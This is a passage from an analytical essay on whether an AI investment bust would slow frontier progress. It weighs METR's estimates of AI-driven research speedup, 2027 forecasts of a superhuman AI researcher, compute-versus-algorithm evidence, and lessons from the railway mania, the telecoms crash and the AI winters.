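The estimate also depends on how the benchmarks are analyzed. Lorica notes that different methods gave an acceleration of between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and that including models from other labs lowered the estimate to 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other caveats from METR. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But METR thought its estimate could be too low if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds progress further.

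Anthropic employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, where users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same factor. For example, a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait a week for an experiment to finish.

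Some readers questioned whether the trend had become steeper at all. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress was equally fast before and after it. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. A forum user, dprkay (2026), replotted METR's data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep fit quite well. On that reading, Anthropic's progress still sped up considerably, but part of the doubling was a one-time gain.

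The study challenges the theory of Whitfill and colleagues that a lasting speedup in progress requires faster growth in compute. It does not refute the theory, because METR's confident statement is about training compute, while in the theory better methods come from compute used for experiments. Anthropic rented large amounts of new capacity in 2026, and its researchers could have used some of it for experiments.

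Anthropic's progress accelerated while its compute was still growing, so ruling out faster compute growth as the cause does not show that the acceleration would continue if compute growth stopped. The AI assistants also need chips, and a lab with too few might have to ration use of the assistants. METR foresaw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the following 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study and had little confidence in that conclusion. A financing squeeze could create a compute shortage that did not exist in October.

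### Forecasts of automated research in 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published a new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times the historical rate. METR's figures imply roughly the same, since 80 percent of a 90 percent increase is 72 percent. In the scenario, AI provides that much acceleration five months later.

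The forecasters had not expected this. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that their timelines had hardly changed. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines of the group, gave a 50 percent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. They define this as AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers but no AI. After METR's report, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

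They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line gave the second half of 2027, extending the growth in productivity that employees reported gave mid-2028, and extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI had automated gave late 2027. They also took their existing computer model, which simulates many possible futures, and kept only those in which AI was providing a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026. In half of those, a superhuman AI researcher arrived by February 2027. Requiring the simulations to also match an estimated 1.2-fold acceleration in May made the date later, because it ruled out many of the futures with the fastest growth.

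The methods agree fairly well, but they are far from independent. Most rely on data from Anthropic, and the forecasters said METR's report had influenced them more than any other source. If AI caused 30 percent of the acceleration rather than 80 percent, they kept the wrong simulations. They published quickly and warned that their modeling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would undermine the main conclusions.

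Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that timelines should be shorter but thought some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He thought many forecasters were only catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress for months, so the report should not have surprised them.

If the AI Futures Project is right that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027, a cut in capital spending that year would come too late to prevent it, because the labs would still have most of the compute they had planned for the first six months after the cut. The cut could still affect what the AI researcher did next, since the researcher would need chips for its experiments.

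### Doubts from real work

Other evidence suggests that AI is much less useful for ordinary research than these forecasts imply. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's time horizon and the forecasts built on it exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can score as a success or failure, so they tend to leave out messy work with unclear goals.

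Naam compared the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their employees use AI. He found that the length of real research tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart had predicted, and that the gap was widening.

He used hardly any data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures, so his findings and METR's may both be right. Anthropic may have moved ahead of OpenAI, or AI may have become much better at tasks with clear answers and only slightly better at the rest. METR itself warned that such uneven improvement could make its index exaggerate progress. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that capabilities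 relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

If Naam is right, compute and human researchers still determine how fast most labs make progress, so a bust would delay progress longer than it would if AI were already doing much of the research. His argument gives little reason to dismiss the danger altogether, because he describes current AI as impressive, and AI that improves more slowly on messy work could still become dangerous later.

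### Whether better methods can replace chips

Estimates suggest that past AI progress has depended on both better methods and more compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. If its researchers kept finding improvements at that rate, a lab with a fixed number of chips would nearly triple its effective compute each year.

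Even so, compute contributed more to the actual gains. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary of the same research, attributes 60 to 95 percent of the improvement to increases in compute and training data, and 5 to 40 percent to new algorithms. The range is wide because the two grew together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

Many of the measured improvements in methods may also have depended on growing compute. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, changing some statistical assumptions could alter estimates of software progress by almost a factor of ten, and much of the gain might come from a few innovations that save more compute the larger the training run. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed for a small model by a factor of two, and that factor doubles with every tenfold increase in model size. For a model 10,000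 times larger, the method would cut the compute needed by a factor of 32. Someone comparing the best models over the years would see rapid algorithmic progress from a single discovery. If labs stopped making larger models, the saving would stop growing.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier work implied that algorithms had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations on small models and added estimates from other research, they could explain less than a 100-fold improvement. They could explain almost 7,000-fold only when they included the way compute savings grow with scale. Most of that came from the switch to the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older design grew with training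 compute. On this evidence, slower compute growth would slow algorithmic progress even if researchers had as many ideas as before.

Better training data is a partial exception. Epoch AI thinks improvements in data quality may account for most software progress. A lab could keep improving its data without larger training runs, but it would still need money for expert help or compute to generate and test the data.

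It is harder to determine whether AI researchers could make up for a shortage of experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one analysis, labor could replace compute fairly easily, so a lab with many AI researchers could keep improving its methods with a fixed number of chips. Their second analysis took into account that useful experiments may have to be nearly as large as the strongest current models, and so need more compute as those models grow. There, labor could not replace compute, and even a vast number of AI researchers would mostly be waiting for chips. The data from these four companies could not show which analysis was right.

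The version of the theory that includes researchers gives a rough condition for software progress to keep accelerating without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues use estimates for OpenAI that give labor a weight of 0.67 in research and put λ/β at 0.95. Suppose AI systems do all the research with a fixed amount of compute, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles the useful research they do. Progress would keep accelerating only if the product of 0.67 and 0.95 were greater than 1. The product is about 0.64, so the speed-up would fade as improvements became harder to find.

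However, more efficient algorithms also make the AI systems that do research smarter. If each doubling of efficiency roughly tripled the useful research these systems did, progress would be just fast enough to sustain itself. Nobody has measured the actual increase, and the calculation assumes that labor can partly replace compute, which Whitfill and Wu could not establish.

The earlier example, in which a time horizon of 16 hours takes 13.5 months to reach 167 hours, gives a sense of how much this disagreement matters. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that training compute directly accounts for about half of the growth in the time horizon and that better methods account for the rest. The table shows how long the same increase would take if compute grew half as fast.

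| What happens to algorithmic progress when compute growth halves | Months from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|
| It halves too, because it depends only on experiment compute | 27 |
| It slows somewhat less, because the lab keeps hiring researchers | 25 |
| It continues at its previous rate | 18 |
| It continues at its previous rate, and AI had already raised that rate enough to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast | 16 |

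In the last row, better methods account for so much of the progress that slower growth in training compute delays it by only two and a half months. The evidence on scale and experiments suggests that the last two rows understate the delay, at least for a slowdown that lasts several years. They are more plausible for a one-year slowdown, since researchers could still use ideas they had already tested, and a lack of new chips would take time to slow the development of better methods.

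### A crisis at the labs

In an exchange about his earlier post *Bubble, Bubble, Toil and Trouble* (2025), Mowshowitz claimed that a financial crisis would have at most modest effects on AI timelines. A reader replied that the laboratories depend on raising capital.

Mowshowitz's claim is reasonable for a valuation crash, or for a squeeze that lasts a year or less, because the labs' compute would probably keep growing. The claim is much harder to defend if companies halve their spending for several years. The formula of Whitfill and colleagues implies that AI would then become capable of month-long tasks more than two years later than it would under the spending analysts had forecast. Someone who thinks AI will soon automate its own research could still call the effect modest, but they would be relying on the evidence from Anthropic.

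The reader's point applies best to OpenAI, which needs outside money to meet its commitments. But when dangerous AI arrives depends on whichever lab builds it first. If OpenAI ran out of money while Google and Anthropic kept growing, those two labs could hire its researchers and rent its data centers, and the first dangerous system might arrive only slightly later. A financing squeeze would delay that system by years only if it slowed the strongest remaining lab.

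## What the railway and telecoms busts did to the technology

Investors in British railways lost heavily in the 1840s, as did investors in telecoms networks after 2000, yet trains and the internet kept spreading. People who expect AI to survive a bust largely unharmed often cite this history. But people can use a technology more while companies build less of it, and companies can keep building while research stalls. To estimate AI risk, a forecaster needs to know how the crashes affected research as well as use and construction.

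### British railways after 1845

By 1843 Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway connecting almost all its major cities. Good harvests and rising dividends then set off the Railway Mania, in which share prices doubled and promoters proposed more than a thousand new railways. According to Andrew Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), share prices peaked in July 1845 and had fallen 64 percent by October 1849.

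Construction spending kept rising long after share prices had turned. It peaked in 1847, when it came to 6.7 percent of Britain's annual output according to Campbell and Turner (2015), in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* Odlyzko's figures show how the network grew:

| Year | Railway investment (£ million) | Miles open | Revenue (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 5.0 | 2,148 | 5.0 |
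| 1845 | 13.1 | 2,441 | 6.1 |
| 1846 | 30.0 | 3,036 | 7.5 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 3,945 | 8.4 |
| 1848 | 33.1 | 5,345 | 9.8 |
| 1849 | 24.8 | 6,032 | 11.4 |
| 1850 | 13.1 | 6,621 | 12.7 |
| 1852 | 9.7 | 7,336 | 15.0 |
| 1856 | 9.0 | 8,707 | 22.0 |

Nearly two-thirds of the railway miles open in 1850 had opened after 1845. Building continued after share prices fell partly because investors bought shares in installments and had already promised much of the money for 1847. By the time they lost hope, the companies had spent so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it. Even a banking panic in the autumn of 1847 had little effect on railway investment.

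Competition also kept the established railways building. Campbell and Turner compare the railways' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would have been better off if none had expanded, but any company that stood still would have lost traffic to its rivals. They measured the competition by removing one stretch of track at a time from a map of the network and checking whether passengers could still make their journeys by rail. The share of stretches with no substitute fell from 67 percent in 1843 to 29 percent in 1850.

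Parliament authorized about 9,800 miles of railway between 1844 and 1848, but the network grew by only about 5,300 miles between 1843 and 1852, so companies left nearly half of the authorized miles unbuilt. Odlyzko's own figure of about 60 percent built seems to include the 2,000 miles that were already open. According to the website *Railway Mania*, companies dropped many schemes because investors could not pay their installments.

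Investors lost money even though railway traffic kept growing. The new lines cost about 50 percent more than their promoters had projected and earned 30 to 40 percent less. Revenue per mile fell by 27 percent between 1845 and 1848 and took until 1856 to recover. Total revenue still doubled between 1845 and 1850, and freight revenue nearly tripled.

Railway construction did eventually slow. By 1852 investment was 78 percent below its peak, and it stayed low for the rest of the decade. The network grew by 35 percent in 1848, but by only about 4.5 percent a year between 1852 and 1860. The next boom to add as much track came in the 1860s (Odlyzko, 2022, *The railway mania of the 1860s*). The crash was probably not the only cause of the slowdown, because most large towns already had a railway and the newer lines served less populated districts.

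An earlier railway boom went better for investors. Annual railway investment rose from £3.3 million in 1836 to £11 million in 1839, despite a crash in 1837, and the lines eventually proved profitable. In *This time is different*, Odlyzko (2010) calls the episode a successful mania. He thinks it misled investors in the 1840s, who remembered that the 1837 crash had proved premature and expected their own losses to reverse as well.

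### Telecoms and the internet after 2000

The Nasdaq fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002. Many of the companies that failed were websites with few customers, but the larger losses were in telecoms. US long-distance carriers increased their capital spending by 29 percent a year from 1996 to 2001, according to Eli Noam's *Fundamental instability* (2006). *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) traces the boom to new technology and changes in regulation, which made demand very hard to forecast.

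Telecoms executives forecast internet traffic badly. In September 2000 an executive at UUNET, a large internet carrier, claimed that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years, when traffic was doubling about once a year. Over four years, the claimed rate would multiply traffic by about 65,000 and the actual rate by about 16.

In a 2002 talk, *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, Odlyzko estimated that the potential capacity of US carriers' fiber networks grew about 500-fold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, while demand for long-distance capacity, including voice calls and private company networks, grew about fourfold. Carriers increased their miles of fiber fivefold, and new equipment that sends many colors of light down one strand let each fiber carry 100 times as much data.

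By September 2001, shares in communications equipment makers had fallen 86 percent from their March 2000 high, according to the Dallas Fed. The industry had more than 60 bankruptcies by 2002, and Noam reports that it cut its capital investment by half. The cut was gradual. Telecoms infrastructure spending in the wealthy countries of the OECD fell 16 percent, from about $230 billion in 2000 to $194 billion in 2001, according to the Australian consultancy Caslon.

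Estimates of how much fiber carriers left unlit vary partly because they cover different networks. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (January 2002) gave an estimate of 95 percent. The consultancy TeleChoice studied 22 routes between 12 US cities and found that carriers had lit 22 percent of the fibers, or about 150 of the 690 on an average route, according to Channel Futures (2001). A widely circulated figure of 3 percent was the investment bank Merrill Lynch's estimate of how much of the network's capacity customers were using, rather than how much fiber was lit. Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* reports that the bank put that figure at 10.7 percent for 2002. It also quotes a fiber manufacturer, which had an obvious interest in the matter, calling the talk of a glut much too pessimistic.

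Even an accurate figure for dark fiber would exaggerate the waste. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* explains that fiber is a small part of a network's cost. Carriers pay much more for rights of way and digging, so it makes sense to lay extra strands in a trench and add the expensive equipment at each end when customers need it.

Internet use kept growing through the telecoms bust. Odlyzko estimated that US backbone networks, the main long-distance links of the internet, carried 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes in December 2000 and 80,000 to 140,000 in December 2002, so traffic roughly quadrupled in the bust's two worst years. Growth then slowed, but Odlyzko still put it at 50 to 60 percent a year in 2008, according to a critical blog post, *How fast is Internet traffic growing?* (2008). If traffic grew at least that fast every year from 2002 to 2007, as the post implies, it rose more than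 sevenfold. The post objects that Odlyzko used only public data, which would leave out traffic on private networks.

Lower prices helped. Noam reports that the price of long-distance circuits fell by 50 to 70 percent each year from 1998 to 2003. At 50 percent a year, a circuit that cost $100 in 1998 would have cost about $3 in 2003. US output per hour of work grew by roughly 3 percent a year from 2000 to 2005, at least as fast as in the late 1990s. Companies were probably still learning to use the computers and networks they had bought during the boom, though many also cut staff, which raises output per hour regardless of technology.

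Construction took much longer to recover. Companies laid comparatively little new fiber for most of the decade, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. US companies installed 19 million miles of fiber in 2011, the most since 2000.

Noam writes that the equipment manufacturing sector collapsed and that telecoms research and development "withered". This is the best evidence from either bust of how a bust affects research, and it counts against the reassuring view that technological progress is unharmed. Internet traffic could keep growing because the boom had already produced both the fiber and the equipment to send far more data through it.

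### Perez's theory of technological revolutions

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez explains such episodes as part of a recurring pattern. She identifies five technological revolutions since 1771, beginning with mechanized cotton mills and ending with computers and telecoms. The railways belong to the second. Each revolution lasts roughly half a century and has two main periods with a crash between them.

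In the installation period, investors who see poor returns in older industries put money into the new technology. Early successes attract more money, until investors are paying for infrastructure well ahead of demand and share prices no longer reflect profits. After the crash, governments write new rules for finance and industry, and managers who want steady growth gain influence over financiers who want quick returns. In the deployment period that follows, the infrastructure is already there and the technology is cheap, so businesses throughout the economy reorganize around it and its benefits spread more widely.

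The theory fits the railways and the internet quite well. If AI follows the same pattern, a crash might even help the technology spread, because the data centers of bankrupt owners would become cheap for everyone else.

Critics object that Perez built her theory from technologies that survived. She chose revolutions that had transformed whole economies, which excluded any technology that never recovered from its crash. Nuclear power looked like a candidate in the 1960s, but US utilities canceled around a hundred planned reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, and the country then built very few for decades. To learn how often a technology recovers, a historian would have to start with every boom, including those in technologies now mostly forgotten. Greenwood, Shleifer and You did choose their cases by how fast share prices had risen, but they recorded what happened to the shares, not the technologies.

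The theory also gives little guidance on timing. In Perez's scheme, the deployment period after the 1929 crash began only around the end of the Second World War. It is unclear which period AI is in, because AI could be a late product of the computer revolution, whose crash came in 2000, or a revolution of its own, whose crash may have just begun.

Perez may be right about all five revolutions, but deployment means the rest of the economy adopts a technology. A forecaster could expect AI to spread through every office in the 2030s and still think the strongest models will improve more slowly after a bust.

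### How AI differs from railways and fiber

Railway tunnels last for more than a century and optical fibers for decades, so both could sit unused until demand grew. AI chips wear out within several years, so a long bust would hurt AI more than the earlier busts hurt the railways or the internet. A bust of a year or two would do less damage, because most of today's chips are new. Data center buildings and grid connections last longer and, like the telecoms companies' trenches, would make it cheaper to expand again.

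AI also lacks the huge reserve of unused capacity that the telecoms industry had. Assuming US long-distance networks were about the right size in 1997, their fiber could have carried about 125 times the actual demand by the end of 2001 if carriers had put the latest equipment on all of it. Demand that doubled every year would have taken seven years to catch up. In *Growth of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko were more optimistic, expecting supply and demand to roughly balance within a few years. In late 2026, by contrast, companies renting out AI chips had customers waiting. If spending stopped, any growth in the use of AI would have to come from more efficient models or from taking chips away from research.

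AI differs most from railways and telecoms in how the technology improves. Railway engineers could design a better locomotive without first doubling the length of the track, and the cost of building a railway had little to do with how much money investors had to spend. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko 2012) puts that cost at £35,700 per mile in 1844, before most of the boom, and £35,100 in 1851, after the crash. Telecoms research depended more on investment, because carriers' orders paid for the equipment makers' laboratories. AI research depends on it even more directly, because the experiments themselves need chips. A long bust is therefore much more likely to slow the AI frontier, unless software-only acceleration has begun.

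Who provided the money also affected how quickly construction stopped. Individual investors supplied almost all the railways' money. These shareholders had no right to get their money back, and they owed further installments even as share prices fell. Telecoms companies borrowed far more, and InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?* put their debt at $650 billion. When revenue fell short of expectations, they still owed interest, and lenders had little reason to lend them more.

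AI developers and their suppliers fall somewhere between the railway companies and the telecoms carriers. The hyperscalers' cash flow and signed leases make a sudden stop in construction less likely, but CoreWeave and Oracle look more like the telecoms carriers and could stop building quickly.

The survival of large, profitable companies is the best reason to expect AI spending to continue. Hank Smith, an investment strategist whom NHPR quoted in November 2026, did not expect companies such as Meta and Apple to go out of business the way many dot-coms had. Some railway and telecoms companies also survived their industries' busts. The major railways cut their dividends after the mania but kept paying them, and the regional US phone companies suffered least in the telecoms crash.

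But a company can survive a bust by spending less. After the telecoms crash, according to Noam, telecoms companies tried to survive rather than expand. Hyperscalers might instead behave like the established railways and keep building for fear of losing customers to one another. That seems more likely as long as each believes AI could take over its main business. Shareholders could still persuade them to stop if new data centers earned as little as the railways' new lines did.

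### When the cuts would come

The two cases imply different dates for a cut in AI spending. Railway construction peaked two years after share prices and fell to less than a quarter of its peak over the next four years. Counting from October 2026, AI spending on the same schedule would peak in 2028 and fall to that level around 2032. Telecoms spending was already falling in the year after share prices peaked, which for AI would be 2027. Two cases are too few to establish a normal delay, and companies can cancel chip orders more easily than railway companies could abandon half-finished lines.

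An investment cut that followed either the railway or the telecoms timeline would do little to delay a superhuman AI researcher if one is due in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects. Forecasters who expect such a system in the mid-2030s should give more weight to both cases as signs that a bust could delay it, because construction stayed low for several years after each crash.

The history gives good reason to expect people to keep using AI after a crash and companies to finish many of the data centers they have begun, but little reason to expect frontier research to keep its pace. Neither railways nor the internet needed rapidly growing amounts of infrastructure just to make the next technical advance, and the telecoms industry cut its research when the money ran out.

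## What the AI winters did to AI research

AI research has lost much of its funding twice before, in periods known as AI winters, when money and interest collapsed after disappointed expectations. The first began in the mid-1970s, following earlier cuts to machine translation research, and the second began in 1987. They are closer to the present case than the railway or fiber busts because they show what happened to AI research itself when funding fell.

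### Machine translation

In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated a small set of carefully chosen Russian sentences into English. US government agencies funded further research for about ten years, then asked a committee called ALPAC whether it was working. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that no computer could usefully translate general scientific text without human help, and that none would soon.

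The committee's evidence was mostly practical. People who read raw machine translations of physics papers were 21 percent slower and had 29 percent lower comprehension than people who read human translations. Human editors could repair the text, but edited machine translations cost the Air Force $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 for outside translators. Translators were also easy to find. About 500 were registered with the US Employment Service in Washington as looking for work, and it had no full-time vacancies for them.

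ALPAC still wanted the government to support the study of language with computers. Its chairman, John Pierce, suggested spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on four or five research centers, partly because small experiments had proved so misleading. The public heard a harsher message when Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that the committee did not advocate any further spending on machine translation research.

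The ALPAC committee estimated that $20 million had been spent on machine translation. In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) thinks the figure was closer to $12 million or $13 million, because the committee's total included computer equipment and loosely related work. After the committee's report, substantial US funding for machine translation stopped for about twenty years. Wayne State University's project ended in 1972. The University of Texas project ended in 1975 and restarted in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens. Lehmann, who led the Texas project, recalled in *Machine Translation Resurrected* that the National Science Foundation took no further interest in machine translation until 1985.

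But sponsors were evidently losing confidence before the committee reported. Hutchins notes that projects at Washington and Michigan closed in 1962 and Harvard's closed in 1964, and that Georgetown had received no funding since 1963.

### The Lighthill report and the cuts of the 1970s

In Britain, the universities of Edinburgh and Sussex wanted expensive American computers for AI research. According to the Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025), the cost seems to have worried the Science Research Council, which funded most university science. The council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician famous for his work on fluids, for an independent opinion of the field, and he spent 39 days on it. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council gave him an early steer, and that he had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems.

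Lighthill's survey appeared with replies from other scientists in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He approved of AI research that automated particular tasks or modeled the brain. He criticized the work in between, which he called "building robots" and which included general problem-solving programs. He thought this work had failed, mainly because of what he called the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must consider grows very rapidly with the size of the problem.

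A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that checks everything must examine about 1,200 sequences to look one move ahead for each side, 1.5 million for two moves and 1.8 billion for three. A computer 1,000 times as fast could search only about one move further in the same time. Lighthill noted that successful programs avoided this combinatorial explosion by using detailed knowledge that people had written into them, which made them useless outside their own subject.

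Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that the work Lighthill condemned was basic research into how any mechanism can produce intelligent behavior, and that the other two kinds of work could hardly flourish without it. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, pointed out that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and cited authors but no specific papers.

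The critics failed to save the funding. British universities and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, and only a few universities kept substantial AI groups. Figures for the total cut are scarce. Large-scale support returned after a 1982 review, when AI became part of Alvey, a £350 million computing research program.

In the United States, a 1969 law pushed DARPA, the military's research agency, towards projects with a direct military use. In the mid-1970s, DARPA stopped funding a speech recognition program that had cost about $3 million a year. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled talk at DARPA of cutting some groups' contracts from $2 million a year to almost nothing.

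People disagree about how bad the 1970s were for AI research. The historian Thomas Haigh argues that there was no winter then, and Nils Nilsson, who worked on AI at the time, remembered the decade as the field's most exciting period. The term "winter" fits Britain and machine translation better than American AI as a whole.

### Expert systems and the second winter

The next boom, in expert systems, matched Lighthill's advice fairly closely. An expert system is a program that applies rules based on the knowledge of human specialists. One of them, XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to choose the right components for its customers' computers, saved the company an estimated $40 million over six years. By 1985 companies around the world had spent more than $1 billion on AI, mostly on their own AI departments.

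Expert systems had trouble with anything their programmers had not foreseen. They could not learn, so programmers had to add and revise rules by hand, and each new rule could conflict with old ones. The systems remained useful for some narrow jobs, but far fewer than buyers had hoped.

Many expert systems ran on Lisp machines, computers designed for Lisp, the main programming language of AI. Manufacturers had built only about 7,000 by 1988. In 1987 cheaper general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems could do the same work, and a market worth about half a billion dollars collapsed within a year. Lisp Machines, one of two companies that researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had founded to sell the computers, went bankrupt in 1987. By one count, more than 300 AI companies had closed, gone bankrupt or been acquired by the end of 1993.

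Government funding also fell. DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years, though much of that went to chips and computers rather than AI. Jack Schwartz, who took over the agency's computing office in 1987, regarded expert systems as little more than clever programming and made deep cuts to AI funding. A few projects survived, including a logistics planner that the US military used in the Gulf War.

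The initiative was partly a response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982. Japanese officials wanted computers that could hold conversations, translate languages and reason like people. Early reports gave a budget of $850 million, but later estimates put the government's spending at about $400 million. The project ended in 1992 without reaching those goals.

### Research during the winters

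Important research continued through both winters. In 1976 Harpy, a DARPA-funded program, recognized speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, as long as speakers kept to a fixed grammar. In 1972 Lighthill had thought learning to recognize many people's speech was feasible only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan published the neocognitron, a forerunner of the neural networks that later transformed image recognition.

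The most important result was backpropagation, a method of calculating how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error, so that training can adjust all the connections at once. Developers still use it to train language models. Paul Werbos described it in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but few people noticed until David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their work on it in 1986. That was during the boom, a year before the Lisp machine market collapsed. But companies were putting most of their money into expert systems, and neural networks had been unfashionable since 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book about the limits of simple ones.

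In 1989, during the second winter, Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a neural network to read handwritten zip codes. Lighthill had written that recognizing handwritten characters "appears completely out of reach". Around 1990, IBM researchers used the records of the Canadian parliament to teach a computer to translate French into English, without writing grammar rules. In 1992 another IBM program, TD-Gammon, learned backgammon by playing against itself and became almost as good as the best human players.

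Bell Labs and IBM could afford this because their parent companies earned their money elsewhere. The money for advances in computing power also came mostly from outside AI. ALPAC noted in 1966 that the computer industry paid for its own machines and that research on language had played only a minor part in improving them. Intel's leading microprocessor had about 5,000 transistors in 1974 and 3.1 million in 1993, and businesses buying ordinary computers paid for most of that progress. The collapse of Lisp machines even helped researchers, who could now do the same work on cheaper computers.

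AI is much less able to rely on this today. AI companies are the main customers for the most advanced AI chips, and no other industry would buy as many if those companies stopped.

The winters also damaged the field. According to Hutchins, researchers kept quiet for years about any interest in machine translation, and US research in languages other than English suffered while other countries made progress. Edinburgh's work on Freddy II, a robot that could assemble toys from a heap of parts, ended in 1976. Hinton finished his doctorate at Edinburgh two years later, had trouble finding funding in Britain and left for California. Many researchers in the 1990s described their work as machine learning or informatics to avoid the name AI.

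Edinburgh is a disputed case. In 1982 Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI research there flourish by letting the university reorganize it and sideline its best-known AI scientist, Donald Michie. The claim is weak evidence because it comes from a letter, quoted by Agar, in which Lighthill was defending his own record. Lighthill also blamed the departures of two other leading researchers on earlier difficulties in Edinburgh rather than on the cuts.

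Nobody knows how much sooner the later breakthroughs would have come with steady funding. Backpropagation went largely unused for twelve years after Werbos described it. With more funding, researchers might have adopted it earlier, though the computers of 1974 would still have limited them to very small networks.

### Failed methods and lost funding

The slow progress during both AI winters is not good evidence that the shortage of money slowed research. Funders cut their support largely because the methods had failed to deliver, and those methods would have made slow progress even if funding had continued. Hand-written grammars could not cope with ordinary language, general problem-solvers ran into the combinatorial explosion, and expert systems could not learn.

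Research that kept its funding helps show how much the cuts delayed progress. Japan funded the Fifth Generation project for its full ten years, but the project still missed its most ambitious goals. Europe and Japan also continued working on machine translation after the American cuts. They built systems that were useful for some purposes, but fluent translation of general text came only with programs that learned from very large amounts of text. More American funding in 1967 might have produced fluent translation sooner, but probably not decades sooner, because there wasn't enough digital text or computing power.

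AI's technical failures do not fully explain the winters. The Science Research Council's worry about the price of computers had little to do with whether AI worked, and Lisp machines failed partly because cheaper computers replaced them. The history of neural networks suggests that some cuts also hit research that would have succeeded.

In 2026 this common cause is mostly missing. The sell-off began with a neocloud's debts rather than with disappointing models, and METR's evidence from Anthropic points to faster progress. OpenAI is the closest parallel, because its sales stalled after GPT-6.2 disappointed customers, but that is one company's model. A forecaster who expects slow progress after this crash because progress was slow after 1974 and 1987 is mistaking a symptom of slow progress for its cause. The comparison would hold if new models stopped improving across several labs, because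 investors would then have the same reason to leave as the funders of the 1970s and 1980s.

The AI winters are weak evidence that AI research can easily survive a loss of money. Neither winter cut funding to a field whose main methods were working well, so neither shows what would happen if a bust did that now. Research was also much cheaper then. The $3 million a year that Pierce wanted for American computational linguistics would be roughly $30 million today, and OpenAI's research compute alone cost nearly 170 times that in 2024. A small group with a shared computer could keep working on an idea through the 1970s, but it could not train a frontier model now.

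### An observer in 1974

Suppose someone in 1974 worried that AI might one day cause a catastrophe. She had reason to think it could happen soon, because Lighthill had received letters from "able and respected scientists" who thought that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. Suppose she gave dangerous AI a 30 percent chance of arriving by 1994, a 50 percent chance of arriving later and a 20 percent chance of never arriving. She also gave it a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrived, whenever that was.

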